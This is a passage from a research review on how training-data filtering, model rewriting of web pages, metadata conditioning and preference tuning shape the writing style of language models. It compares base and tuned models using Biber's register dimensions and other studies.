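How strictly a developer filters also matters. According to *GneissWeb*, FineWeb-Edu's usual threshold keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, and a threshold one grade lower keeps 5.4 trillion. The choice of classifier matters as well. In one crawl, Su and colleagues counted 11.4 million documents that FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-fasttext rated as high quality, but both classifiers gave that rating to only 10.1% of them. FineWeb-Edu's most frequent sites included Britannica and NASA. DCLM-fasttext's included HuffPost and a fan fiction archive, and two sites carrying material from the message board 4chan were among its top thousand but not FineWeb-Edu's. Su and colleagues score each page with three classifiers, one of them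 DCLM-fasttext, and use the highest score. Combining classifiers this way lets more through, because a page can count as high quality if any one of them scores it highly.

### Votes as a sign of quality

Popularity has served as a quality filter. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and its training set, WebText, which contained millions of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected the links from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3, then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages. OpenAI's code page, *gpt 2*, describes the votes as a rough indicator that other users had found a link interesting, whether because it was educational or funny.

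A link needed only three votes, so it could qualify by making a few people angry. Given the cut-off date, the collection covers Upworthy's most popular years, so some Upworthy articles probably qualified. OpenAI took the text of the linked pages and not the Reddit discussions about them, so the votes favoured whatever Reddit users liked to share from other sites.

DCLM-fasttext uses votes differently, to choose examples of good writing for the classifier to match. Li and colleagues took questions from the forum Explain Like I'm Five that had a score of at least 0 and at least three comments. They paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, if that answer scored at least 5, and broke ties by choosing the longest. These answers affect the final corpus even if they aren't in it, because pages that resemble them get higher scores. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language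 Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the reference set consists mostly of instructions, questions and answers, with little that resembles an encyclopedia or a book.

It is hard to say how much the votes contributed. Li and colleagues tried several reference sets and tested the resulting models on 22 tasks. The mixture of synthetic answers and Reddit explanations scored 41.0, against 35.7 for Wikipedia. OpenWebText2, an open recreation of WebText, scored lowest at 34.7, so pages chosen by votes on links were a poor standard of quality. However, the winning mixture also differed in format and subject, and the team did not test unpopular Reddit answers for comparison. The researchers also tested popularity measured by links. They divided a corpus into fifths by PageRank, which measures how prominently other sites link to a site, and every fifth produced a worse model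 than a random sample of the whole.

An upvote on an explanation is more like a rater's approval in preference tuning than like a click on a headline. Readers may upvote an explanation for its clarity, its confidence or a good joke, and these experiments don't show that hooks earn upvotes. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also reports testing the combination of OpenHermes and Reddit explanations for its final filter.

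### Having a model rewrite the web

A developer can also have a language model rewrite a page and train on the result. Su and colleagues did this for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC corpus. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, produced about 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens by rewriting pages from Common Crawl. For pages with low quality scores, they prompted the model to paraphrase the text in the style of Wikipedia.

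Paraphrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia could remove its hook. For example, an invented page might begin, "She opened the fridge and finally understood her electricity bill." The paraphrase might begin, "A worn door seal can increase a refrigerator's electricity consumption." This keeps the fact but drops the unnamed woman and gives the answer immediately. Outrage framing could disappear in the same way. A paraphrase of a post about a council's decision to sell a playground would include the decision but leave out any claim that someone was laughing.

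Pages with high quality scores went through the Wikipedia prompt and four others, which asked for a condensed version, a passage containing only the useful knowledge, an organised list of key facts, and up to eight questions with answers. The list prompt alone produced 203 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus. That happens to match the share of listicles that Wettig and colleagues found on the web, although a list of facts has no teasing title. Rewriting can therefore remove a platform habit such as the teasing title while adding more text in the list format that listicles depend on.

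The rewriting model also adds its own patterns to the text. Although several prompts required plain text, Su and colleagues still had to strip out the asterisks that produce bold type. They also removed the label "Paraphrased Text:", which none of their published prompts called for. A preference for certain sentence lengths or transitions is harder for software to remove than a fixed phrase, and a new model trained on over a trillion tokens of such text could learn that preference before any post-training. Li and colleagues instead left out all crawls from 2023 onwards, partly to avoid filling their corpus with machine-written text.

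Nemotron-CC still contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text, and its generated questions and answers follow the unaltered passage they are about. The published corpus includes the low-rated pages in both original and rewritten form. When Su and colleagues trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, they used only material graded medium or better, so the original versions of the worst pages had no influence on that model.

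Rewriting is attractive because it improves test results. Replacing low-quality pages with paraphrases raised a test model's average score from 52.5 to 54.0, and replacing some repeated copies of good pages with synthetic versions raised it from 55.8 to 56.7. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) mention rewriting as an alternative to discarding poor documents. They cite *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes it as a way to get more and better data. Wettig and colleagues note that rewritten text would keep the original proportions of topics and formats. That seems right for topics, but turning a news story into eight questions and answers changes its format.

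Su and colleagues did not check the rewritten text for factual accuracy, and they list a loss of diversity among the possible risks. They also measured only benchmark scores, so the effect on a model's own writing is unknown. They did train one model on original low-quality pages and another, with the same settings, on a version of that data with those pages paraphrased, so counting the hooks in what the two models write would show whether removing a style from the training data also removes it from the model's writing.

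## How a model stores a style and how later training changes its frequency

A base model stores a style only as a pattern in the probabilities it gives to possible next words. It has no list of styles and no setting for how often to write a hook. Treating the model as a mixture of the kinds of source in its corpus helps predict how a prompt or further training would change the pattern.

### The mixture account

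Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate the idea with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Slightly simplified, their equation is:

p(text | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(text | s)

The context is everything the model has received so far, and s is a kind of source. The weight of that source, p(s | context), is the probability that a text with this beginning comes from it. p(text | s) is the probability that such a source would contain the text. Σₛ adds up the products of these two probabilities over all sources. In the full version, the continuation also depends directly on the context, which keeps it on topic.

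Suppose a corpus has only three kinds of page, and a user gives the base model a neutral opening about back pain. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of source | Chance of a hook | Weight after the neutral opening | Weight after a medical web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listicle sites | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Blogs | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Medical pages | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| Whole mixture | | 26.3% hooks | 4.4% hooks |

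After the neutral opening, the chance of a hook is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.01, or 26.3%. If the user puts the address of a medical site above the same opening, the weights change from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and the chance falls to 4.4% without any change to the model.

The same arithmetic applies to filtering. If a developer removed every listicle site from this corpus, blogs and medical pages would have equal weights. The chance of a hook after the neutral opening would then be 10.5%, because the blogs would still supply some hooks. A filter that removed only the listicle sites' most breathless pages would instead lower those sites' 50% hook rate.

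An ordinary model has to infer the source from the context, so whoever writes the context can influence which source it infers. Castillo and colleagues point out that a few sentences in the style of Reddit could put a model into "Reddit mode". They built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives a description of the coming text through a separate channel, which the text cannot alter. Adversarial prompts that overrode the intended style in comparable models mostly failed on this one.

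### Adding web addresses to the training text

The mixture is only a description, since nobody builds a model with a compartment for each source. Some of the best evidence that the description is good comes from experiments that tell a model where each document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document for the first 90% of pretraining. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without domain names. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

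The researchers then replaced each domain name with a random string, and the average score stayed the same. The benefit must therefore have come from learning which documents came from the same site. This suggests that those documents share many features a model can use.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a web address changes what a model writes. They had a standard model and a model trained with addresses each produce 4,096 short texts, first with no prompt and then after en.wikipedia.org, and scored the texts with a toxicity classifier. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models' texts, but more for the model trained with addresses. The standard model's result is more relevant here because its developers had never labelled its documents. It had presumably learned from links and citations in ordinary web text what kind of writing goes with Wikipedia's name. Toxicity overlaps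 with outrage framing but is not the same thing. Gao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, come closer to the platform habits. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on documents with their full web addresses, then had it continue the words "Paris is known for" under three different addresses:

- Under medicalxpress.com, it wrote about medical discoveries.
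- Under nytimes.com, it wrote "4 things" and numbered them: big, beautiful, rich and old.
- Under reddit.com, it named four things and then began a sentence with "What if I told you".

Given the same short prompt, one model produced a hook under one address and, oddly, a miniature listicle under the newspaper's. These are single samples, and the researchers used a technique that amplifies the effect of the address, so the samples illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to measure its strength. The model had learned only from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, so the filter left enough of both habits for the model to reproduce them.

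Fan and colleagues also trained a model on WebOrganizer's labels for topic and format. Topic labels had an obvious effect on the text. Format labels had a subtler one, such as the promotional tone produced by Spam/Ads. When they strongly amplified the labels for fashion and personal blogs, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup", so weighting one kind of source heavily enough can apparently override the subject.

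A real model probably distinguishes much narrower sources than the three in the table. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels speed up pretraining only when they are fine-grained. Free-form descriptions of topic and format helped, but WebOrganizer's 576 combinations of topic and format were too coarse. If a model's sources are as narrow as this suggests, it may have no single "listicle" component that a developer could find and turn down.

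Labels can also make a model worse at inferring a text's source on its own. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels had more trouble inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. Some released models are nevertheless trained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large model of that name, describes putting content type, language, domain and source in front of each training example.

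### Tracing sentence patterns to the training data

Another way to connect a model's style with its sources is to look for the same sentence patterns in both. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) does this with OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. The paper replaces each word with its part of speech and defines a template as any part-of-speech sequence that recurs often in a set of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit the same template, although the only word they share is "a".

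When OLMo summarised film reviews, 97.0% of its summaries contained at least one common six-word template, compared with 46.4% of summaries by people. The human rate again depended heavily on the register. In reviews of medical evidence, which people write to a formula, 83.3% of the human texts contained a template, compared with 74.0% of OLMo's.

The researchers then took 10 billion tokens of OLMo's pretraining corpus and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech. This list included 75% of the model's templates but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences. They also checked copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. The first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens, already gave the templates higher probabilities than other sequences.

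This shows that the patterns were present in the pretraining data and that the model learned them before post-training. It is weaker evidence that the corpus caused their high rate in summaries, because a construction that is common in English will be common in both a corpus and a model's output, and Shaib and colleagues did not train a model on an altered corpus. Templates would also be poor at detecting clickbait cadence, because sentences such as "This is not a saucepan" and "This is also a saucepan" have the same sequence of parts of speech.

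More recent work traces a pattern to particular documents and finds that its frequency in the training data can be a poor guide to its influence. Given little direction, many current models write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched the training data of OLMo 3 for 11 unusual words typical of such stories. At least one appeared in about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training. These were under 4% of the stories and fewer than one in a million of all the documents the model learned from, yet they had a disproportionate influence on what it wrote.

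Why they had so much influence remains unclear. Hamilton and Mimno suggest testing whether training favours the stories least likely to contain anything unsafe. Platform habits could therefore be rare in the corpus and still common in the output, and the documents responsible may have entered during post-training.

### The ideal result of preference tuning

Preference tuning usually has two aims that pull against each other. Developers want answers that earn a high reward, which is a score from a model trained to imitate raters' choices. They also want the tuned model to stay close to the model they started with, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from it. If training found the best possible balance, the result would be:

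p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(r / β) / Z

Here x is the request and y is one possible answer. The starting model, which in practice has usually been through instruction tuning already, gives this answer with probability p_base(y | x), and the tuned model gives it with probability p_tuned(y | x). The reward for the answer is r, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. Dividing by Z, which is the same for every answer to x, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

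*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. The penalty is β times the average logarithm of p_tuned / p_base. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that, at the best balance, tuning changes the logarithm of each answer's probability by r/β plus a constant. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

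Reward affects the frequency of a rhetorical habit only through the difference in reward between answers with the habit and answers without it. Suppose that a model ends 2% of its answers with a hook, and that these answers score 2 units of r/β higher than the rest. Before dividing by Z, tuning multiplies their probability by exp(2), about 7.39, which raises it from 0.02 to 0.148. The other answers stay at 0.98, so the new rate of hooks is 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.98), or about 13%. If answers with hooks instead score 2 units lower, the multiplier is exp(−2), about 0.135, and the rate falls to about 0.3%.

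Tuning multiplies the odds of the habit by a fixed factor. A 2-unit preference would raise a habit's frequency from 50% to 88%. In the earlier kitchen example, the increase in lists from 12% to 70% of answers would require a preference of about 2.8 units.

A small preference among raters can therefore have a large effect if β is low. Halving β doubles r/β, so the same preference for hooks that raised their rate from 2% to 13% would instead raise it to 53%, with no change to the raters, the reward or the pretraining corpus.

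The formula also applies to mixtures. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two components, in which a suitable reward moves their weights exactly to the desired values. If raters favour answers that read like medical pages, tuning can raise the weight of the medical-page component without changing the listicle component itself, so a prompt can still bring out the listicle style.

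Under the formula, no habit disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a version of this, in which the ideal tuned model gives every option some probability if the starting model does. A model can therefore still be able to use a habit that it almost never uses by default.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The reward is an imperfect measure because raters' choices partly reflect familiarity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that already have a high probability under the base model, even among answers matched for correctness. A reward that captured raters' choices perfectly would include this bias. Suppose the base model uses one of two openings 80% of the time, and the bonus for familiarity equals β times the logarithm of the base probability. The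 formula then squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, and the common opening rises to 94%. Pretraining thus affects the result through both the base probability and the reward.

Real training can also fail to reach the balance the formula describes. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of mathematical datasets, each with a recognisable format. They then rewarded the models for solving arithmetic problems correctly, regardless of format. The models quickly settled on the format of a single dataset.

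One model, with 150 million parameters, initially gave 62% of its answers in the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of another, TinyGSM. Within one pass through the training problems, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format. A second model, pretrained with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with similar proportions. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate than its others, but it ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's format almost exclusively and became less accurate overall.

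This is close to the experiment needed to test whether models inherit platform habits, because the two models differed only in their pretraining mixture. The first model's original proportions would not have helped predict the outcome. However, these were tiny models solving arithmetic problems, and the preferred format changed with model size, so the result may not carry over to hooks in a commercial assistant.

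In another of these runs, one format took over, although under the formula more than one should have survived. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and β was 0.001, so r/β was 1,000. At that value, wrong answers should have almost vanished, while correct answers kept their original proportions to one another. Raising β to 0.01 preserved some answers in another format. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. A real network may be unable to reproduce the ideal distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one correct answer. When β is small, reward matters so much that training drifts towards repeating one answer.

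The collapse onto one option can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that on prompts where a model should choose evenly among several options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between options exceeded 14 units, or odds of more than a million to one. Starting from even odds, the formula would need a preference of 14 units to produce such a gap, seven times the preference in the hook example.

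*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match, so collapse is not inevitable. It also cites work showing that variety falls most at different training stages in different model families, so preference tuning cannot explain every fixed habit.

### How quickly style changes compared with facts

The reweighting formula does not describe instruction tuning, which has no reward. Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of texts. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) separated the effects of fine-tuning on topic, style and facts.

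They took 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 1,000 ordinary web documents, and had ChatGPT rewrite them so that only one property changed. One version of an abstract about a rare tumour was a casual passage beginning "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma". Another kept the academic style but was about financial fraud, and a third kept the style and general subject but contained false facts. Human checkers judged that about 95% of the rewrites followed the instructions.

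Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million PubMed abstracts and tracked the probability the models assigned to different versions of an abstract. Academic style and biomedical topics became much more likely, and these two shifts accounted for most of the change, while learning facts contributed a small part. Probability fell faster for styles further from the training text, such as rap, than for closer ones, such as casual writing.

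The style change was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where the models learned it from 1,000 to 10,000 documents. When the researchers let only 0.02% of a Llama model's parameters change, its style shifted about as much as when they let all of them change, but it learned facts considerably less well. A higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) strengthened the style shift but did not help with learning facts. Mixing Wikipedia text into the training data reduced the shift only slightly.

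This would be expected if fine-tuning mostly changes how heavily the model weights styles it already has. Learning new facts requires it to store something new. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that factual learning is slow. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on facts about new people, models learned very little and lost much of what they knew about others. Testing how well a style shift withstands later training requires separate experiments.

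A few thousand instruction-tuning answers with the same kind of opening could therefore change how an assistant begins, however common that opening is on the web. Closing hooks may change more slowly, because Zhang and Wu found a much weaker shift in style beyond the first hundred tokens of a text, although it kept growing with more training. They worked with whole documents, so the pattern might differ in a chat, where the answer follows a user's request. They also measured the probability that models assigned to prepared texts and did not count habits in what the models wrote.

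## How base and tuned models differ in overall style

Post-training could push a model's style towards platform writing or away from it, because the reweighting formula applies to any feature that raters reward. To find out which way real models have moved, researchers have compared the grammar of text by base models, tuned models and people, mostly using a method that is older than the web.

### Biber's dimensions

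The linguist Douglas Biber published the method in 1988. It starts from 67 features that a program can count, such as contractions, past-tense verbs, questions and prepositions. Many of these rise and fall together. A phone call between friends is full of contractions, "I" and "you", while a tax guide has few of these and many nouns. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups measurements that vary together, to reduce the features to six dimensions, based on texts from 23 registers. Each dimension is a scale with a different kind of text at either end.

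A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature rates. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists Biber's weights. On the first dimension, contractions have a weight of 0.90 and nouns −0.80. If a text is 2 units above average for contractions and 1 unit below average for nouns, measured on a common scale, these two features add 2 × 0.90 + (−1) × (−0.80), or 2.6, to its score.

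This first dimension runs from involved writing, which is personal and interactive, to informational writing. Contractions, "I", "you", questions, emphatic words such as "really" and verbs such as "think" raise the score. Nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives before nouns lower it. The invented line "This is not a saucepan. It is a revolution." has several involved features in nine words: "this" and "it" as pronouns, "is" twice as the main verb, and "not". Hooks also depend on pronouns and wh-words. But friendly conversation has all these features too, so a high score doesn't identify clickbait.

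The fourth dimension measures overt persuasion by counting infinitives, the modals "will", "would", "should" and "must", verbs such as "insist", and clauses with "if" or "unless". "If you want to save your back, you must act now" would score highly. "The council sold your children's playground, and the developers are laughing at you" contains none of these features, although it is plainly meant to make someone angry. Biber's list also omits bullet points, bold type and em dashes. The dimensions can show a general drift in style, but they are therefore a poor way to count any of the four platform habits.

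### Llama 3 before and after post-training

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of base models with their own tuned versions. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts from academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, had each write roughly 500 more words, and compared the results with the human author's second passage. They excluded every text for which any model gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

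Four of the models were base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only in tuned form. The table shows each model's rate for ten of the 66 features the researchers counted, as a percentage of the human rate.

| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B tuned | GPT-4o |
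|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
| Nouns such as "development" | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Pairs of words or phrases joined by "and" | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| Adjectives before a noun | 43.8 | 83% | 104% | 150% |
| Negation with "not" | 9.7 | 107% | 78% | 61% |
| Emphatics such as "really" | 9.2 | 75% | 98% | 68% |
| Contractions | 18.1 | 129% | 139% | 60% |
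| "Be" as main verb | 30.0 | 101% | 100% | 63% |
| Infinitives | 16.5 | 113% | 132% | 83% |
| Verbs such as "insist" | 3.2 | 137% | 90% | 116% |

This invented sentence illustrates the features at the top of the table: "Facing pressure on its budget, the council approved the disposal of the playground, to the disappointment of residents." It opens with a present participial clause, which people use about once in 500 words and GPT-4o uses four or five times. It also turns a feeling into a noun, "disappointment". The sentence reports the same event as the outraged version, but without mockery.

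Reinhart and colleagues conclude that tuned models write less like humans than base models do, and they attribute much of the difference to instruction tuning. The large gaps in the first three rows support this conclusion. Still, the tuned Llama is closer than the base model to the human rate on four of the ten features here, including emphatics and adjectives. The conclusion is about the overall profile of features, to which a few features with very large changes contribute a lot.

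The evidence on involved writing is also mixed. GPT-4o uses fewer contractions, emphatics and forms of "be" than people do, which makes its writing more informational. But post-training left Llama's use of "be" almost unchanged and slightly increased its contractions. The persuasion features are mixed too, since infinitives became more common in the tuned Llama and verbs such as "insist" became rarer. Negation fell in both tuned models, but staged contrasts may not have, because a model could use "not" less often overall and still put a larger share of its negations into such contrasts.

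Vocabulary changed in the same direction as grammar. Both GPT-4o models used words such as "tapestry", "palpable" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did, and certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. The base models' word choices were much closer to people's. Reinhart and colleagues interpret the favoured words as a sign of a tendency to write grand but hollow summing-up sentences. Such sentences exaggerate, but they sound more like a commemorative speech than a clickbait headline.

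The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the author of a passage from its grammatical features alone. It chose correctly among the human author and the six models 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. It mostly confused the two sizes of the same model, so size apparently made little difference to style. Only 4.2% of the machine-written passages were classified as human.

A base model may use each feature as often as people do and still write badly. The smaller base Llama used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single document. An average over thousands of texts can look normal even when one of them is like this.

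### Sixteen models on Biber's scales

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design but scored whole texts on Biber's six dimensions. They took texts from BE21, a collection of contemporary British writing, and gave the first 500 words of each to 16 models at various settings. They then compared what each model wrote with the rest of the original text.

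Human authors also change style partway through a text. In this collection, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on the first dimension than the first parts, which means that people became more informational as they went on. Milička and colleagues therefore divided each model's shift by a measure of how much the two human parts differ:

b = average of (human second part − model's text) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

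Suppose the human second parts average −5 on the first dimension, a model's texts average −11, and the standard error is 0.3. Dividing the 6-point difference by the standard error gives a b of 20. To rank the models, the researchers combined the six values of b into one distance by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. A model with values of 20 and 15 on two dimensions and 0 on the others would have a distance of 25.

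These numbers make the differences in style look larger than they are. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same difference gives a larger b in a larger collection. With 400 texts, 20 standard errors equal one standard deviation, a clear difference that still leaves plenty of overlap between human and machine texts.

Most models shifted the texts from involved towards informational writing. They also made references more explicit, spelling out who or what a sentence is about instead of relying on words such as "here" and "yesterday". This is roughly the opposite of a hook, which withholds such details. The models matched the amount of storytelling in the texts much more closely.

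The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to human style. Its overall shift was comparable to the difference between the two parts of a human text. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did very well, especially on explicit reference, where most other models failed. In the Czech version of the experiment, the best model's distance from human style was close to 40, a level that even the worst models in English barely exceeded. No base model in the study worked properly in Czech, so the comparison between base and tuned models essentially applies only to English.

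The evidence on persuasion is much thinner. Davinci-002's texts differed significantly from the human ones on this dimension, as they did on involvement and narrative, so even an untuned model can miss the human level. Llama's base version reproduced the human profile well, but its tuned version failed completely on some texts. Those failures cluster at about 7.5 on persuasion and −30 on involvement, which probably reflects broken output more than a tendency toward persuasion. Milička and colleagues do not include persuasion in their examples of dimensions on which most models moved the same way. An interactive version of the results, the Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, plots each text separately, so readers could exclude the failures and check whether the remaining texts had moved.

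One passage from the study shows a risk in relying on Biber's dimensions, because a text can pick up a platform habit while its other features become more informational. The original is a memoir about the meaning of hope. Llama's base version continues in the same uncertain, personal voice, while GPT-4.5 writes of hope: "It's not apologetic; instead, it is brave, grounding, life-giving." Milička and colleagues point to the many adjectives, which make the text more informational on Biber's scale. But the sentence also uses a staged contrast of the kind found in clickbait. A single example can't show how often the model does this.

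### Newer models and other kinds of prompt

Nieth and colleagues prompted seven tuned open models, including Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, with descriptions of a situation rather than the start of a human text to continue. For a conversation, the prompt gave details such as the speakers' ages and jobs, their location and their topic. The other four registers were introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories from a Reddit forum, and BBC news. All the human texts predate the release of ChatGPT, so the human baseline excludes chatbot output.

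The team reduced each text to its rates for the 67 features and calculated how similar any two texts were on a scale from 0 to 1. In words, their distance between a human collection and a model's collection is:

distance = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If the first two averages were 0.60 and 0.70 and the last were 0.60, the distance would be 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.20, or 0.10. Two collections with the same distribution of features would have a distance close to zero. When the researchers repeatedly compared two samples of human texts from the same register, the distance rarely exceeded about 0.0025.

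Every model was further from human writing than that in every register. The gap was particularly large in conversation, where all seven models were less involved than people. Human texts tended to be more persuasive than the models' on wikiHow and in the short stories. This is the most direct evidence that tuned models write less persuasively than people, though it covers two of the five registers and includes no base models.

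The features that distinguish these models are largely the ones Reinhart and colleagues found. In every register, the models used longer words than people did. They also used more present participial clauses and more nouns such as "development", except for the Qwen models in fiction. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. The models' texts also varied less than the human ones in every register except conversation.

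Conversation is an awkward test, however, because the human texts are transcripts of people talking, while a model asked to write a conversation may reasonably produce something closer to a script. The researchers also started each of the model's answers with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which may have pushed it towards its usual assistant style. They reworded the instructions four times and the ranking of the models stayed the same, but all the versions they published begin the answer in a similar way.

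Editing experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare each edited essay with its original. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when models made only minimal edits to people's essays, pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%. When people revised essays, the rate of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. In a separate comparison, essays written with a model's help had about half as many pronouns as those people wrote alone. Losing "I" and "you" makes a text less involved, and nobody had asked for a change of register.

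More recent commercial models vary more on simple measures. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares reviews of scientific papers by people and by 12 models. The human reviews score at a US school grade of 13.1 on a standard readability formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 is close at 13.7, while Llama 3.3 70B reaches 25.4. GPT-5-mini uses the longest words, averaging 6.61 letters compared with 5.80 for people.

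All 12 models also score lower on vocabulary variety in the same comparison, but that score is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews average 516 words and the human ones 155, so the model's ratio should be lower even if its vocabulary is the same. The readability scores don't have this length bias, and they suggest that post-training doesn't inevitably produce dense, long-winded prose.

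### Different prompts for base and tuned models

The main weakness of these comparisons is that base and tuned models did different tasks. In both continuation studies, the base models received only a passage to continue, while the tuned models also received an instruction. Reinhart and colleagues asked for exactly 500 words in the same style, tone and diction. Milička and colleagues asked for at least 5,000 words and added that the text did not need to be factually correct. Any of these requests could affect the tuned models' writing.

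Removing the instruction does not solve the problem, because when Milička and colleagues gave tuned models only the passage, the models tended to treat it as a task and summarised it, rated it or answered questions in it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models on an unrelated task, gave base and tuned models identical prompts and acknowledges that this could be unfair to the tuned ones, whose training prepared them for questions. It therefore tested 21 tuned models again in their own question format. A style study could similarly test both base and tuned models with the bare passage and with the same instruction above it.

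A prompt alone can change a model's style as much as moving to a new generation of models does. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction and then with the long set of instructions that OpenAI had used in ChatGPT. With the long instructions, its style grouped with that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o instead of with its own style under the short instruction, and it came last or nearly last in the English ranking.

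This result doesn't undo the finding about tuned models, because their prompts included instructions to match the human style. Following those instructions should, if anything, have brought their output closer to the human text. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) likewise finds that prompting only marginally reduces ChatGPT's differences from people. The same features also increase in tuned models whether the prompt contains a passage to continue or a description of a situation, so the wording of one prompt is unlikely to be responsible.

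Continuation has another limitation for studying platform habits. Nieth and colleagues object that 500 words of human text already supply the patterns of the register, so the model only has to continue them. The task therefore mostly tests whether a model can imitate a style, and a model that imitates a memoir well could still open every answer to an ordinary question with a hook. None of these experiments measures everyday chat, where "you" is more natural because the assistant is addressing a particular person.

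Cleaning the texts can also remove what a researcher wants to study. According to the Czech National Corpus, which hosts the texts from Milička and colleagues' study, the team deleted phrases such as "I'd be happy to continue" from the tuned models' output. That is sensible for comparing prose styles, but a study of closing hooks would need the uncleaned texts, because assistants put their offers of more help at the end of an answer.

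### Chatbot text in newer base models

A comparison with a base model also assumes that the base model learned from human writing. That assumption is harder to defend now that developers train on rewritten web pages and the web contains chatbot output. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which scientists value because it is free of radioactive contamination. They could not rule out that Llama's base version had learned from other models' texts.

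A base model that has already picked up a chatbot's style will resemble its tuned version more closely, so comparing the two will understate what post-training does. In this study, Llama's base version came closer to human style than davinci-002 did, despite possible contamination of this kind. These two base models differ in so many other ways that the result can't settle how much contamination matters.

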